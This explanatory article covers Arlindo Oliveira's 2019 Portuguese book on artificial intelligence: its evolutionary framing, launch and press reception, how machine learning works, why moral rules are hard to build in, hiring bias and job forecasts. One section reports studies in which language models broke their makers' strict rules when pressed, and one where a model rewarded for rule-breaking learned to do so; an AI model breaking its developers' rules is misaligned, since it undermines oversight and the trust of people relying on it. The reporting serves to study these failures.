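# Arlindo Oliveira's "Inteligência Artificial" (2019): its account of AI, its forecasts and its reception in Portugal

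## The book, its author and its reception in Portugal

*Inteligência Artificial* ("Artificial Intelligence") is a short book for general readers by the Portuguese computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira. The Portuguese foundation Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos (FFMS) published it in January 2019. Oliveira explains what artificial intelligence (AI) is, how it relates to human intelligence and how far the technology had come. He then considers how it may affect jobs, the distribution of wealth and, in the very long run, the human species. He wrote the essay in 2017 and 2018, according to *Arlindo Oliveira and the Future of AI*, an article from INESC-ID, the Lisbon research institute where he works. This was about four years before the chatbot ChatGPT, when news about AI was mostly about board games and self-driving cars.

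The publisher's page for *Inteligência Artificial*, titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos, 2019), lists the book as number 90 in the foundation's series and available only in Portuguese. The book measures 13 by 20 centimetres and is 8 millimetres thick.

### Oliveira and his publisher

In January 2019 Oliveira was president of Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, a post he held from 2012 until the end of 2019. He had studied there before taking a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1994, with a thesis on inductive learning, or how a program can get from particular examples to a general rule. In *É muito difícil introduzir regras morais na inteligência artificial* ("It is very difficult to introduce moral rules into artificial intelligence"), an interview for the weekly Expresso, Virgílio Azevedo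 gives Oliveira's research fields as algorithms, machine learning, bioinformatics and neuroengineering. Oliveira had directed INESC-ID from 2000 to 2009. He had also been president of the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence, according to the business school INSEAD's invitation to a lunch talk of his.

Oliveira had already written for a wide audience before the essay. MIT Press published *The Digital Mind*, his book on artificial intelligence, neuroscience, consciousness and what these might mean for humanity, in 2017. A Portuguese translation followed that autumn and sold well enough to need a second edition, which the national library records as Oliveira (2018), *Mentes digitais, a ciência redefinindo a humanidade*, with 285 pages. Some of the 2019 essay's boldest material was already public by then. In April 2018, according to the list of press appearances he keeps on Instituto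 Superior Técnico's *In the Media* page, he told the business paper Jornal de Negócios that digital minds are a sort of insurance for the human race and might make interstellar travel possible for our descendants. The FFMS essay, a much smaller book, takes up the same idea.

FFMS publishes essays, organises public debates and backs broadcasts. Oliveira had already sat on an FFMS panel about the ethics and morals of robots in September 2018. His essay is for people with no training in AI. INESC-ID's *New Essay on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice from 9 January, recommends it as an approachable description of what AI is and where it might be applied.

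### A history that starts before computers

Oliveira begins much earlier than most introductions to AI, which start with computers, often with the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its start. The Portuguese news agency Lusa described the essay as running from the Big Bang to the future of the human species in the cosmos. Lusa's report survives in English as a blog copy, mundo1phone's *Inteligência Artificial representa risco para empregos e desigualdade* (2019). The publisher similarly opens its description by presenting humans as the most intelligent species known and the product of billions of years of evolution. It therefore considers it unsurprising that they now want to go beyond their own limits by building systems that behave intelligently.

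Azevedo suggested to Oliveira that the book ends up being more a history of intelligence, and asked whether he had needed that history to get to AI. Oliveira answered that it seemed the best way to avoid a short-term view. He wanted to place AI within the larger question of why intelligence appeared, what it is now, and how an artificial kind might replace it.

"Replace" is a strong word for an introductory essay, and the book's structure does much to prepare readers for it. Once they have followed intelligence as something that arose in matter, by stages, over billions of years, a machine version looks like one more stage. This largely persuades them in advance of Oliveira's closing idea, that intelligent machines will be to some extent our descendants. A reader who began in 1956 would need a separate argument to reach it. The long view also leaves less room in such a thin book to explain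 how a given system works or fails. But the evolutionary material was not going to date quickly, as any account of the technology of 2018 would.

### The basic vocabulary

The book's argument relies on a few technical terms, which are defined in a glossary that Oliveira helped to prepare a few months later. Culturgest, a Lisbon arts centre, ran a series of talks on AI in April, May and June 2019 under the title "Applications, Implications, Speculations". Oliveira was one of its four curators and one of its three scientific consultants. Técnico had advertised his book in similar words, as a work on the technologies, applications and impacts of AI with "some speculations". The glossary is at the end of the booklet for the June session, by Russell, Domingos and colleagues, which is also called *Inteligência Artificial* but is a different work from Oliveira's book. The glossary is unsigned, so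 the definitions may not be in Oliveira's own words.

That glossary defines artificial intelligence as the study of artificial systems whose behaviour an informed human being would interpret as intelligent. This usually means making decisions based on observations to reach a goal, as a chess program does when it chooses a move based on the position on the board. The definition depends only on how the system behaves and leaves open whether it understands or feels anything.

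Symbolic AI, which the glossary lists as "classical" or "good old-fashioned" AI, is an older approach dating from the mid-1950s. People explicitly write knowledge and rules into the program. Machine learning is a set of methods that let a system learn from examples to make decisions that nobody programmed. Narrow AI is a system designed for one specific problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the flexibility, adaptability and competence of a human being. In 2019 the glossary's compilers still called AGI purely theoretical, with no known method for building it.

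The compilers note under symbolic AI that "AI" had meant almost nothing else until about a decade before the essay, but that by 2019 most modern systems relied on machine learning. Any picture of AI that Oliveira's readers had therefore probably came from symbolic AI. Much of what he has to explain follows from this change, including his point to Expresso that moral rules are hard to write into systems that learn.

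### The launch at Técnico

The book was on sale by 9 January 2019, when INESC-ID announced an official presentation for the 30th. The presentation took place on Wednesday 30 January in Instituto Superior Técnico's ceremonial hall, according to the school's news report, *Intelligence is a dominant trait*. Azevedo counted more than 200 scientists and academics from various fields there. The school's event notice, *Presentation of the book «Inteligência Artificial»*, gives the date as 10 January, so either the notice is wrong or the organisers moved the event.

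Mário Figueiredo, a Técnico professor and AI researcher, presented the book. He called it very well written and full of information, and told the audience that they did not need to know much about AI to follow it: "You just have to be curious." Oliveira said that he had enjoyed writing it. He described intelligence as a dominant trait and said that the most intelligent species will rule the Earth and, on the most optimistic view, the galaxy. He ended by saying that if humanity goes extinct, "it will be a result of intelligence".

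João Pedro Pereira, a journalist at the daily Público, then moderated a debate on the links between philosophy and AI, what AI can take from neuroscience, AI's recent progress, and whether intelligence needs a body. When asked what to expect next, Oliveira was more modest than in his remarks about the galaxy. He said that completely accurate, high-quality machine translation in real time would be a huge step. Figueiredo chose medical diagnosis and predicted that in 40 years medical imaging would no longer exist in the form people knew at the time.

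### Press coverage, and the missing reviews

Newspapers and radio covered the book quickly, mostly by interviewing its author. Diário de Notícias ran a long interview with him on 24 January, before the launch, about AI, the economy and higher-education policy. Expresso followed on 2 February. A week later José Pedro Frazão interviewed him together with Paulo Gomes about AI and the new book, and on 26 March he discussed it on *Prova Oral*, a popular talk programme with a young audience on the radio station Antena 3.

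Each outlet emphasised a different part of the book. Lusa led with the warning that AI may destroy more jobs than it creates and widen inequality. Expresso chose the difficulty of moral rules for its headline, and Diário de Notícias chose the prospect of sharing the planet with other intelligent beings. These headlines reflect how much ground the short essay covers, perhaps more than it can argue in full. The coverage passed on Oliveira's views, and hardly anyone tested them. Azevedo's questions came closest to criticism. Besides remarking that the book was a history, he objected that technology did not seem to be making life better where freedom and privacy were concerned, and he pressed Oliveira on whether privacy would end.

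The praise at the launch also deserves less weight. Figueiredo knows the field, and his judgement that a beginner can follow the book is useful, but he was speaking at Oliveira's own launch, at a school of which Oliveira was president, and the two men were co-curators of the Culturgest series that spring. No independent critical review has turned up. Oliveira's list of coverage includes João Céu e Silva's December 2017 review, in Diário de Notícias, of the Portuguese edition of *The Digital Mind*, but no review of the 2019 essay. This is weak evidence, since such a list can easily leave out a review, particularly an unfriendly one. Still, it fits the pattern of the press treating the book as an occasion to talk to a well-known expert.

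There are few traces of the essay's later use. INSEAD listed it among Oliveira's three books in the invitation to its Lisbon lunch on 10 October. The year must have been 2019, since the book was already out and he was still president of Técnico. In January 2020 the library of ISCTE-IUL, another Lisbon university, put on an exhibition about AI and society with 73 works from its own holdings and five donated ones. The catalogue, *Inteligência Artificial & Sociedade*, includes *Mentes digitais* but not the FFMS essay. The library may not have owned a copy, but the omission is noticeable because the essay was a year-old general introduction to AI in Portuguese, on exactly the exhibition's theme.

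In March 2024, Mais Educativa's *Entrevista*, an interview with Oliveira about humans and machines, opened with two sentences credited to the book. Both sentences also appear in the publisher's blurb, so the interviewer may not have read the book, but the quotation shows that it was still associated with Oliveira five years after it came out.

### The second FFMS book and the national committee

In 2025 FFMS published a successor, *A Inteligência Artificial Generativa* ("Generative Artificial Intelligence"), about systems that produce text, images and other material on request. According to INESC-ID's article, Oliveira wrote it because he realised after the first essay that public perception of AI had changed radically, as a topic for specialists became a common subject of conversation, especially after ChatGPT appeared.

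However, those words came from a chatbot built on the contents of the new book, and INESC-ID printed its answers as an echo of the author. FFMS had put the chatbot on the book's presentation page so that readers could ask it questions. Instituto Superior Técnico's *Interactive chatbot explains new book by Professor Arlindo Oliveira* reports its slogan, which says that here AI explains itself in Oliveira's words. The chatbot's answers are second-hand evidence of his motives at best, and his own writing has a slightly different emphasis. On his blog, under the heading *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Oliveira says that people should not mistake the surge of interest in these systems for the result of a sudden or mysterious breakthrough, because a long and cumulative scientific development led up to them. He adds that he did not want to write a technical manual, and that enthusiasm should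 come with careful thought about limits and risks.

The new book keeps the method of the 2019 one. The chatbot also said that one of the book's aims was to set AI within the broader evolution of natural intelligence. In 2019 the publisher asked whether machines would ever surpass their creators and what part they might play in the conquest of space. But Instituto Superior Técnico's *Professor Arlindo Oliveira released a book on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a different question for the new book, whether machines will one day have rights and obligations like ours.

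The successor also has an English edition, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which its page lists as an e-book, a paperback and a hardcover. The first essay never got one. The closest the 2019 essay has come is an experiment Oliveira describes on his blog. He loaded the Portuguese text into NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents and can turn them into a podcast, and got back a lively conversation in English. He thought an uninformed listener would find it hard to tell from a real one.

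By this time he had left the presidency of Técnico. Iscte Executive Education's *Arlindo Oliveira* lists him as president of INESC, a board member of the bank CGD and Portugal's delegate to the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD. In January 2025, the month the new book came out, he also became chair of the committee that monitors Portugal's National Artificial Intelligence Agenda. The agenda is part of a national digital strategy that the government had approved on 12 December 2024, and INESC-ID expected the agenda to be presented by the end of March. Three others joined him on the committee: Goreti Marreiros, president of the AI association that he had once led, and Daniela Braga and Paulo Dimas, each representing a consortium with money from Portugal's recovery plan.

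## How machines learn, and why moral rules are hard to build in

Oliveira's claim that moral rules are hard to put into AI follows from how modern systems acquire their behaviour. He explained this in a June 2018 lecture, *Inteligência artificial: oportunidades e desafios* ("Artificial intelligence: opportunities and challenges"), seven months before the book came out, to a lay audience he assumed was mostly lawyers.

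### Programs that nobody writes

Oliveira told his audience that in ordinary computing, software engineers write a program that the computer follows to turn inputs into outputs. He asked them to imagine writing a program that drives a car. The input is the picture from a camera pointing at the road. The output is just two numbers, the angle of the steering wheel and the pressure on the pedals, which is positive for the accelerator and negative for the brake. He said this program was so complicated that nobody had ever managed to write it.

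Machine learning reverses the process. A person drives the car, and the computer receives the camera pictures and the driver's wheel and pedal movements. From these pairs it produces a program that connects the pictures to the movements. The same approach works for reading X-rays and many other tasks. Oliveira saw its great potential in bypassing programmers, who had always been a bottleneck.

The glossary in *Inteligência Artificial Implicações*, Culturgest's booklet for the May 2019 session of the talks Oliveira helped to organise, calls this supervised learning. (In another booklet from the series, Culturgest credits the glossary to Ana Paiva, Oliveira and Mário Figueiredo.) The glossary includes a step missing from the driving example, in which somebody chooses a criterion for scoring each decision. Training then adjusts the system to get the best score on the examples. For the car, the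 criterion might be how close the computer's steering angle comes to the driver's. In reinforcement learning, another type, the system receives feedback on the result only after a series of moves, as in a game of chess.

### Neurons and layers

The most promising learning systems in 2018 were neural networks. An artificial neuron does a very simple calculation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a function to the total.

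Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one neuron helps to decide how hard to brake. Its first input, 0.8, is how much of the lane an obstacle fills, and its second, 0.5, is how far away the obstacle is. The weights are 2 and −1:

(0.8 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1

A common function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 1.1. If the human driver's braking was 1.5, the output is 0.4 too low. Training changes each weight in proportion to this error and to the weight's own input. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, to 2.16. The second rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, to −0.9. The same picture now gives 1.728 − 0.45 = 1.278, which is closer to the driver's 1.5. A computer repeats this over a huge number of examples. In a network with many layers, a technique called backpropagation calculates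 how much each weight should change.

Oliveira used face recognition to explain the layers. The first layers learn to detect simple features such as lines and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into eyes and noses, then into rough prototypes of faces, and the last one identifies whose face it is or detects whether there is one at all. He attributed the recent advance to more data, better algorithms and much more powerful computers. He said the basic ideas had been around since the 1960s.

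A trained network is therefore a long list of weights, and no single weight stands for "nose" or "brake for pedestrians". The glossary's authors put deep networks at the far end of the scale for being hard to interpret, with up to tens of millions of such numbers. (Today's large language models have far more.)

### Oliveira's hiring example

Azevedo asked Oliveira in the Expresso interview whether research on computational morality was the right way to solve AI's ethical problems. Oliveira said that clear moral rules suit symbolic AI, where a programmer can write them down, but that purely symbolic systems had coped badly with real-world uncertainty, even in driving a car. Statistical systems had since replaced them, and he found it hard to see how anyone could build in explicit rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He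 called this squaring the circle. "These systems learn," he said, and they have no place where anyone can write and impose a rule.

His example was software that selects people for jobs. An employer gives the system the CVs and characteristics of many past employees, along with a record of who did well or badly, who was promoted and who lost their job. From this the system learns to pick the "right" people. If the employer then wants to forbid it to select by race, there is no line of code in which to write that rule, and the records may show that earlier managers did select by race.

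Deleting the race column does not solve the problem, and the following invented records show why. All 200 applicants are equally qualified, and past managers hired 60% of group A and 20% of group B.

| District | Group | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 90 | 54 |
| North | B | 10 | 2 |
| South | A | 10 | 6 |
| South | B | 90 | 18 |

Without the group column, the data show only that the managers hired 56 of 100 applicants from North and 24 of 100 from South. If the system selects everyone whose chance of a job was better than even, it takes all the applicants from North and none from South. It therefore selects 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a wider gap than the managers' own, even though its data did not include race. A real CV has many clues to an applicant's group, including schools, hobbies and gaps in employment.

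According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), the journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in 2018, the year before Oliveira's book came out, that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

Oliveira said that nobody knew how to combine statistical systems with high-level rules, but that researchers would have to find ways to do it, at least partially. One hopeful direction was explainability, which means getting a system to show the criteria it uses. A company might discover, for instance, that its software never selects applicants with blue eyes and black hair. He thought people should check that the rules a system has learned are the ones they want, "or at least are good".

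His other qualification was that legislators can easily ban discrimination by software, but compliance is hard to check. Portugal and many other countries already banned racial discrimination in hiring, yet nobody knew whether employers obeyed, because companies disclose little about how they hire. Only extreme cases, such as a firm that has never employed a woman, are easy to prove.

### Pereira's programmed morals

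The best-known Portuguese advocate of programming morality into machines was Luís Moniz Pereira, a retired professor at Universidade Nova de Lisboa who spoke in the same Culturgest series. He argued that machines will have to act where no human can instruct them in time, for example on Mars or after an earthquake, and that they will need moral rules to live alongside people and each other. He also wanted them to be able to refuse orders. In *Da maquinaria da moral à moral da máquina* ("From the machinery of morals to the morals of the machine"), he compares a machine that only follows orders to the defendants at Nuremberg.

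Jornal i (2009) reported that software Pereira wrote with Ari Saptawijaya had given the same answers to moral problems as a human would. Their later book, *Programming Machine Ethics*, describes their methods, which rely on logic programming, where a program consists of explicit facts and rules. In one of Pereira's games, a robot sets out to save a princess. The player gives it new moral rules along the way, which sometimes override the old ones where they conflict, and a thought bubble shows the robot's reasoning.

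This approach lets programmers write a rule and see it at work, which Oliveira found missing in learned systems. But it works because the programmers also wrote the robot's world, where the princess is already labelled and the robot doesn't have to recognise her from a camera image. In his lecture *On Morals for Machines & The Machinery of Morals*, Pereira (2019) says that people do not know their own morals well enough to program them, and that work should start with well-defined norms for particular places, such as a hospital or a library. In an interview for the magazine Visão (Antunes, 2018), he said that robots could start with general rules and have others added for each culture, but that this was many decades away.

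Pereira also agreed with Oliveira about the systems then in use. He said in the same lecture that deep learning cannot justify its decisions to the people they affect, though employers already used it on job applications. He showed that rules can work in symbolic programs, but Oliveira had never denied this, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

Engineers can also put ordinary code around a learned system. A few lines can cap a car's speed whatever the network's output, because speed is a number the code can read. In the hiring table, a check for race would miss the rule "take everyone from North" because the rule does not mention race.

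### Putting the rule into the score

A better reply starts with the scoring criterion, which the driving example left out. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University in Sweden, pointed out in the May 2019 Culturgest booklet that people choose what a learning algorithm maximises. If so, they can include a moral aim. Researchers had already been publishing methods for doing this for several years when Oliveira spoke to Expresso.

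In the simplest version, training minimises a cost:

cost = mistakes + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose a mistake is any decision that differs from the managers' decision in the invented records. "Take everyone from North" makes 68 mistakes, because it takes 44 people from North whom the managers rejected and leaves out 24 from South whom they hired. "Take nobody" makes 80, so with λ at zero the system chooses the North rule. But that rule also has a gap of 80 percentage points, so with λ at 0.5 its total rises to 68 + 40 = 108, and the system drops it.

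The example also shows two difficulties. The system now selects nobody, because district was its only clue. To hire anyone fairly, it needs better information, such as a skills test that both groups pass equally often. The employer also has to keep the race column during training, although the intuitive remedy is to delete it, because there is no other way to measure the gap.

Someone must also decide what counts as fair. Fairness can mean equal selection rates or equal error rates, and a system can meet one definition while failing the other. *Counterfactual Bias Testing* mentions 2020 work by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that the claims of hiring-software vendors often did not match any technically defensible definition of fairness. Still, the method does put a rule into a statistical system, provided that someone can express the rule as a number, which is much harder for a rule like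 "Do not harm a human being".

### Written principles for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, made it possible to write the rules in plain language and train the model on them, an option that hardly anyone was discussing in 2019. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its method Constitutional AI. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses a set of written principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training, so it does not depend only on human feedback. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses these principles to produce artificial training data and rank responses. The principles shape the examples and scores from which the network learns, so their influence is stored in its weights, like everything else it learns, and not in lines of code.

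The principles can be vague. Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared models trained on detailed principles with models trained on only one, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the single principle worked quite well and that the resulting model detected harm better than one trained on human ratings. Detailed principles, however, gave the developers more control over particular behaviours.

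Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In January 2026 the company replaced it with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude struggled to apply the earlier list to new situations. Symbolic AI had a similar weakness. The new document gives reasons for every value and rule, according to *Living constitutions* (2026), and keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping with biological weapons.

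Understanding the rules is no longer the main obstacle. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a strong open model with a constitution in its prompt chose the answer the constitution supports on 98.3% of 240 test questions. Small models that had learned the constitution in training did so on about 67%.

Whether models then behave accordingly is another matter. *SpecEval* (2025) found a gap of nearly 20% between companies in how consistently their models kept to their own published guidelines. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, went further and tested each rule with four prompts, from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break it. They counted violations of the rules that a company's own document words as strict obligations:

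| Model | Company's own document | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude's Constitution | 0 of 88 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | Claude's Constitution | 3 of 87 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's Model Spec | 58 of 160 | 36.2% |

GPT-4o is an old model, and the version tested came out sixteen months before the edition of the Model Spec that Rhodes and Singer used. On a subset of the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, broke 31.7% of the strict rules, while GPT-4o broke 41.5%. OpenAI's document also seems harder to follow, since the two Claude models broke about 19% of its strict rules.

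The exact percentages are uncertain. A Claude model did the marking, and although two markers from other companies ranked the models in almost the same order, their estimates of GPT-4o's failure rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% on the answers they rechecked. Rhodes and Singer also found that their method tends to drop the exceptions from rules, which inflates the number of violations. But even on a generous reading, some models broke rules that their makers wrote specifically for them.

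Later training can also undo rules that a model has already learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a model a written constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules, which it largely learned to do.

Oliveira said that there was nowhere to write rules and impose them. Developers now write moral rules in ordinary prose, and these rules have a large effect on what models do. But he is still right that the rules cannot be imposed, because a learned rule makes bad behaviour less likely, sometimes much less, but cannot exclude it the way a line of code can cap a car's speed.

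### Hiring software in 2026

Oliveira's own example has since been tested on a large scale. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real American job advertisements. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment found among large American employers. Oliveira would have predicted this of a system that learns from human records.

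None of the models from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also preferred women. Gao and colleagues think the reversal probably comes from changes in how companies train models after the initial learning from text, though they did not test this. If they are right, developers can move a system well away from the pattern in its data, which is more than Oliveira expected. But a preference for Black applicants breaks the rule "do not select by race" as much as a preference for white ones. One recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear bias by race or sex, so a model can follow the rule, at least on this narrow test.

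Other tests have had different results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing* describes a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which CV screening with language models reproduced many of the older racial and gender disparities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how the job advertisement is worded. Employers therefore can't safely assume that a model that passed one test will be fair with their own advertisements and applicants.

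Lawmakers have since passed rules on hiring software, the step Oliveira thought easy. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Once the relevant duties take effect, makers of these systems will have to assess them against the Act's requirements and keep monitoring them. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Enforcement has been slower, as he expected. A federal judge in California did not rule until June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants.

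But Oliveira may have been too pessimistic about enforcement. Gao and colleagues showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of CVs and recorded every answer, which nobody could do with a human manager, and they did not need to understand the models' weights. Martin Ford, the American author of several books on AI, said in the May 2019 Culturgest booklet that prejudice is much easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. Outsiders still need access to the system an employer actually uses, which companies rarely volunteer. An audit can also detect only the biases somebody thought to test for. Nobody is likely to check for blue eyes and black hair, so the explanations Oliveira asked for would still be useful.

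## Jobs, wealth and privacy

Oliveira expected AI to change both how many people employers need and how they choose them. He told Expresso that he was an optimist about technology, or rather a realist, but his forecasts for work and wealth were fairly gloomy. He was much more relaxed about privacy.

### The forecast on jobs

Lusa's report, in the English copy on mundo1phone, gives the fullest account of the book's argument about work. Oliveira accepts that new technologies will create new professions, but he doubts that society can retrain the people who lose their jobs, because the changes may be "too fast" and the training "too demanding". He sees signs that AI will probably eliminate more jobs than it creates, since employers will struggle to find enough qualified people.

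This forecast makes claims about speed, retraining and numbers, and each could be wrong even if the others are right. The claim about speed is wrong if threatened occupations shrink so slowly that retirement and ordinary turnover absorb the losses. The claim about retraining is wrong if most people who leave those occupations find work that pays as well or better. The claim about numbers is wrong if the share of people in work does not fall in countries where companies use AI heavily.

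Oliveira's reason for forecasting a net loss of jobs is also weaker than it looks. A job that nobody is qualified to do still exists as a vacancy, and an employer who can't fill it has good reason to raise the pay, train someone or simplify the job. A skills shortage therefore reduces employment only if it lasts, so the forecast depends heavily on retraining.

### The occupations he named

Oliveira's June 2018 lecture lists the work he thought at risk: telemarketing and call centres, driving cars and lorries, secretarial and administrative support, the routine checking of contracts and legislation, and medical diagnosis. He gave a timeframe only for legal work. He said that within five to ten years (by 2023 to 2028), many more systems would profoundly change how lawyers did their work and divided it up, although those at the top of the profession would face no competition for a long time.

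He had opened the same lecture with a warning about forecasts. In 1898 London had 50,000 horses, and people expected manure to bury the big cities, but the combustion engine soon replaced the horses. Oliveira drew from this the lesson known as Amara's law, that people overestimate what a technology will do in the next five or ten years and underestimate what it will do in 30 or more. This is sensible, but it also makes his list hard to refute, because if call centres are still full in 2026, he could attribute the delay to Amara's law.

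### Call centres

Call centres come closest to what he predicted. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, most steeply in the last, after no such falls in the previous 62 quarters, going back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT appeared it stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

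The timing suggests that AI is at least part of the cause. Still, a fall of 5.3% since the end of 2023 is only about 2% a year, and call centres have high staff turnover, so they can usually shrink at that rate by not replacing people who leave. So far the decline has been slower than Oliveira feared.

Employment has even grown in the Philippines, one of the main countries where foreign companies send this work. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports the industry association's figure of 1.68 million workers. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), says that is about 60,000 more than a year earlier. An employers' association has an interest in good news, but its figure can be right even if the world total is falling, because the decline began in rich countries and companies can move calls abroad. Emma Harrington,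 an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making this easier by lowering language barriers. An early translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%.

Punongbayan cautions that Philippine hiring might have been stronger without AI. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, though he thinks the old target was partly wishful. He also cites a 2025 study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, a call centre needs about 13% fewer working hours to resolve the same number of problems, or 15% more work to keep all its staff busy.

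Job counts alone don't show how much of a change in employment is due to AI. Jamaica's outsourcing industry lost a third of its jobs in two years, a far worse fall than the global one. Its leaders, who also have an interest in how the losses are explained, blame low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026).

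The financial incentive to automate is strong. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Where will call center workers go*, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with an AI agent. It also mentions companies that dismissed their call-centre staff and soon had to rehire them, partly because customers strongly prefer to talk to people.

Oliveira's doubts about retraining have held up better than his worry about speed. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of workers in middle-income countries who leave call centres for another job move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These are ordinary job changes, and few of the workers are likely to have had serious training. Better training might therefore still work, but workers are clearly not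 moving into the better-paid fields in large numbers on their own.

### Drivers and radiologists

Driving and radiology remain human occupations even though machines can do some of the work. In 2018 Oliveira described a Tesla driving itself as both frightening and fascinating. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the technical half of his forecast has come true there. Most taxis and nearly all lorries still have human drivers, whose jobs now depend largely on cost, regulators, and how well the systems handle unfamiliar roads and weather.

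In radiology, Oliveira said that computers already beat humans at analysing certain kinds of images in specific cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, went much further in 2016, saying that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, American hospitals were still short of them. Radiologists also decide which scans patients need, compare the scans with patients' histories and discuss them with other doctors. A program that finds tumours faster can also lead hospitals to order more scans. Figueiredo's 40-year forecast for medical imaging runs until 2059 and is more about the technology than the doctors.

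### Jobs in Portugal

In 2025 the book's own publisher released a study of the whole Portuguese labour market. FFMS's *Automação e Inteligência Artificial no Mercado de Trabalho Português* (2025) uses 2021 records of more than 3.2 million workers and sorts 120 occupations by two scores. One is the probability that machines will take over the work. The other is exposure to AI, which the study treats mainly as help for the worker. The foundation's English summary, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence in the Portuguese Labour Market*, gives the results:

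| Category | Automation risk | Exposure to AI | Share of workers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ascending" | Low | High | 22.5% | Primary teachers, accounting specialists |
| "Machine terrain" | High | High | 12.9% | Office clerks, food-machine operators |
| "Human terrain" | Low | Low | 35.7% | Cleaners, fitness instructors |
| "Collapsing" | High | Low | Nearly 29% | Waiters, cooks, mobile equipment operators |

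On these figures, more Portuguese workers are in collapsing occupations than in ascending ones, which fits Oliveira's pessimism. But both scores come from experts' expectations, not records of lost jobs, and earlier estimates of Portugal's automation risk ranged from 36% to 59%. The study also largely assumes that AI helps the people whose work it can do. If accounting software becomes good enough to replace accountants, their high exposure to AI is a danger, and many workers in the "ascending" category should be worried.

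According to Cotrim (2026), in *IA ameaça mais os escritórios do que a oficina* ("AI threatens offices more than the workshop"), a quarter of the jobs that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics analysed have "very high" exposure to AI, while manual jobs that must be done in person are among the least exposed. By this measure, Oliveira's list, which includes secretaries and legal assistants, looks more accurate than the earlier study's, which includes waiters and cooks.

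### Total employment

Oliveira's claim about job numbers has the least support so far. A June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, cited by The Straits Times, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. A review by the International Labour Organization (ILO) the same month concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. According to Contact Center Pipeline (2025), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, even as customer-service work declines. That is slower than the 13% growth of the previous decade.

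None of this rules out a net loss later, particularly since AI has improved so quickly. There are already signs of harm among people starting work. An August 2026 Stanford study of American payroll data found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind employment of their peers in other jobs, largely because employers were hiring fewer of them. The researchers call this descriptive evidence and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

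If AI is the cause, Oliveira's account needs revising. He was thinking of workers who lose a job and have to learn another, but a company can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone, and retraining is little use to somebody who never got a first job. Poorer countries may suffer more from this. According to an ILO paper that Revelio Labs cites, the jobs most exposed to automation there are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into decent work.

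### Who gets the gains

Lost jobs would matter less if everybody shared in what the machines produced. According to Lusa, Oliveira saw a danger that a single company in each field would hold the means of applying AI. He therefore argued that society must spread the economic gains among all its members to avoid widening the gap between rich and poor.

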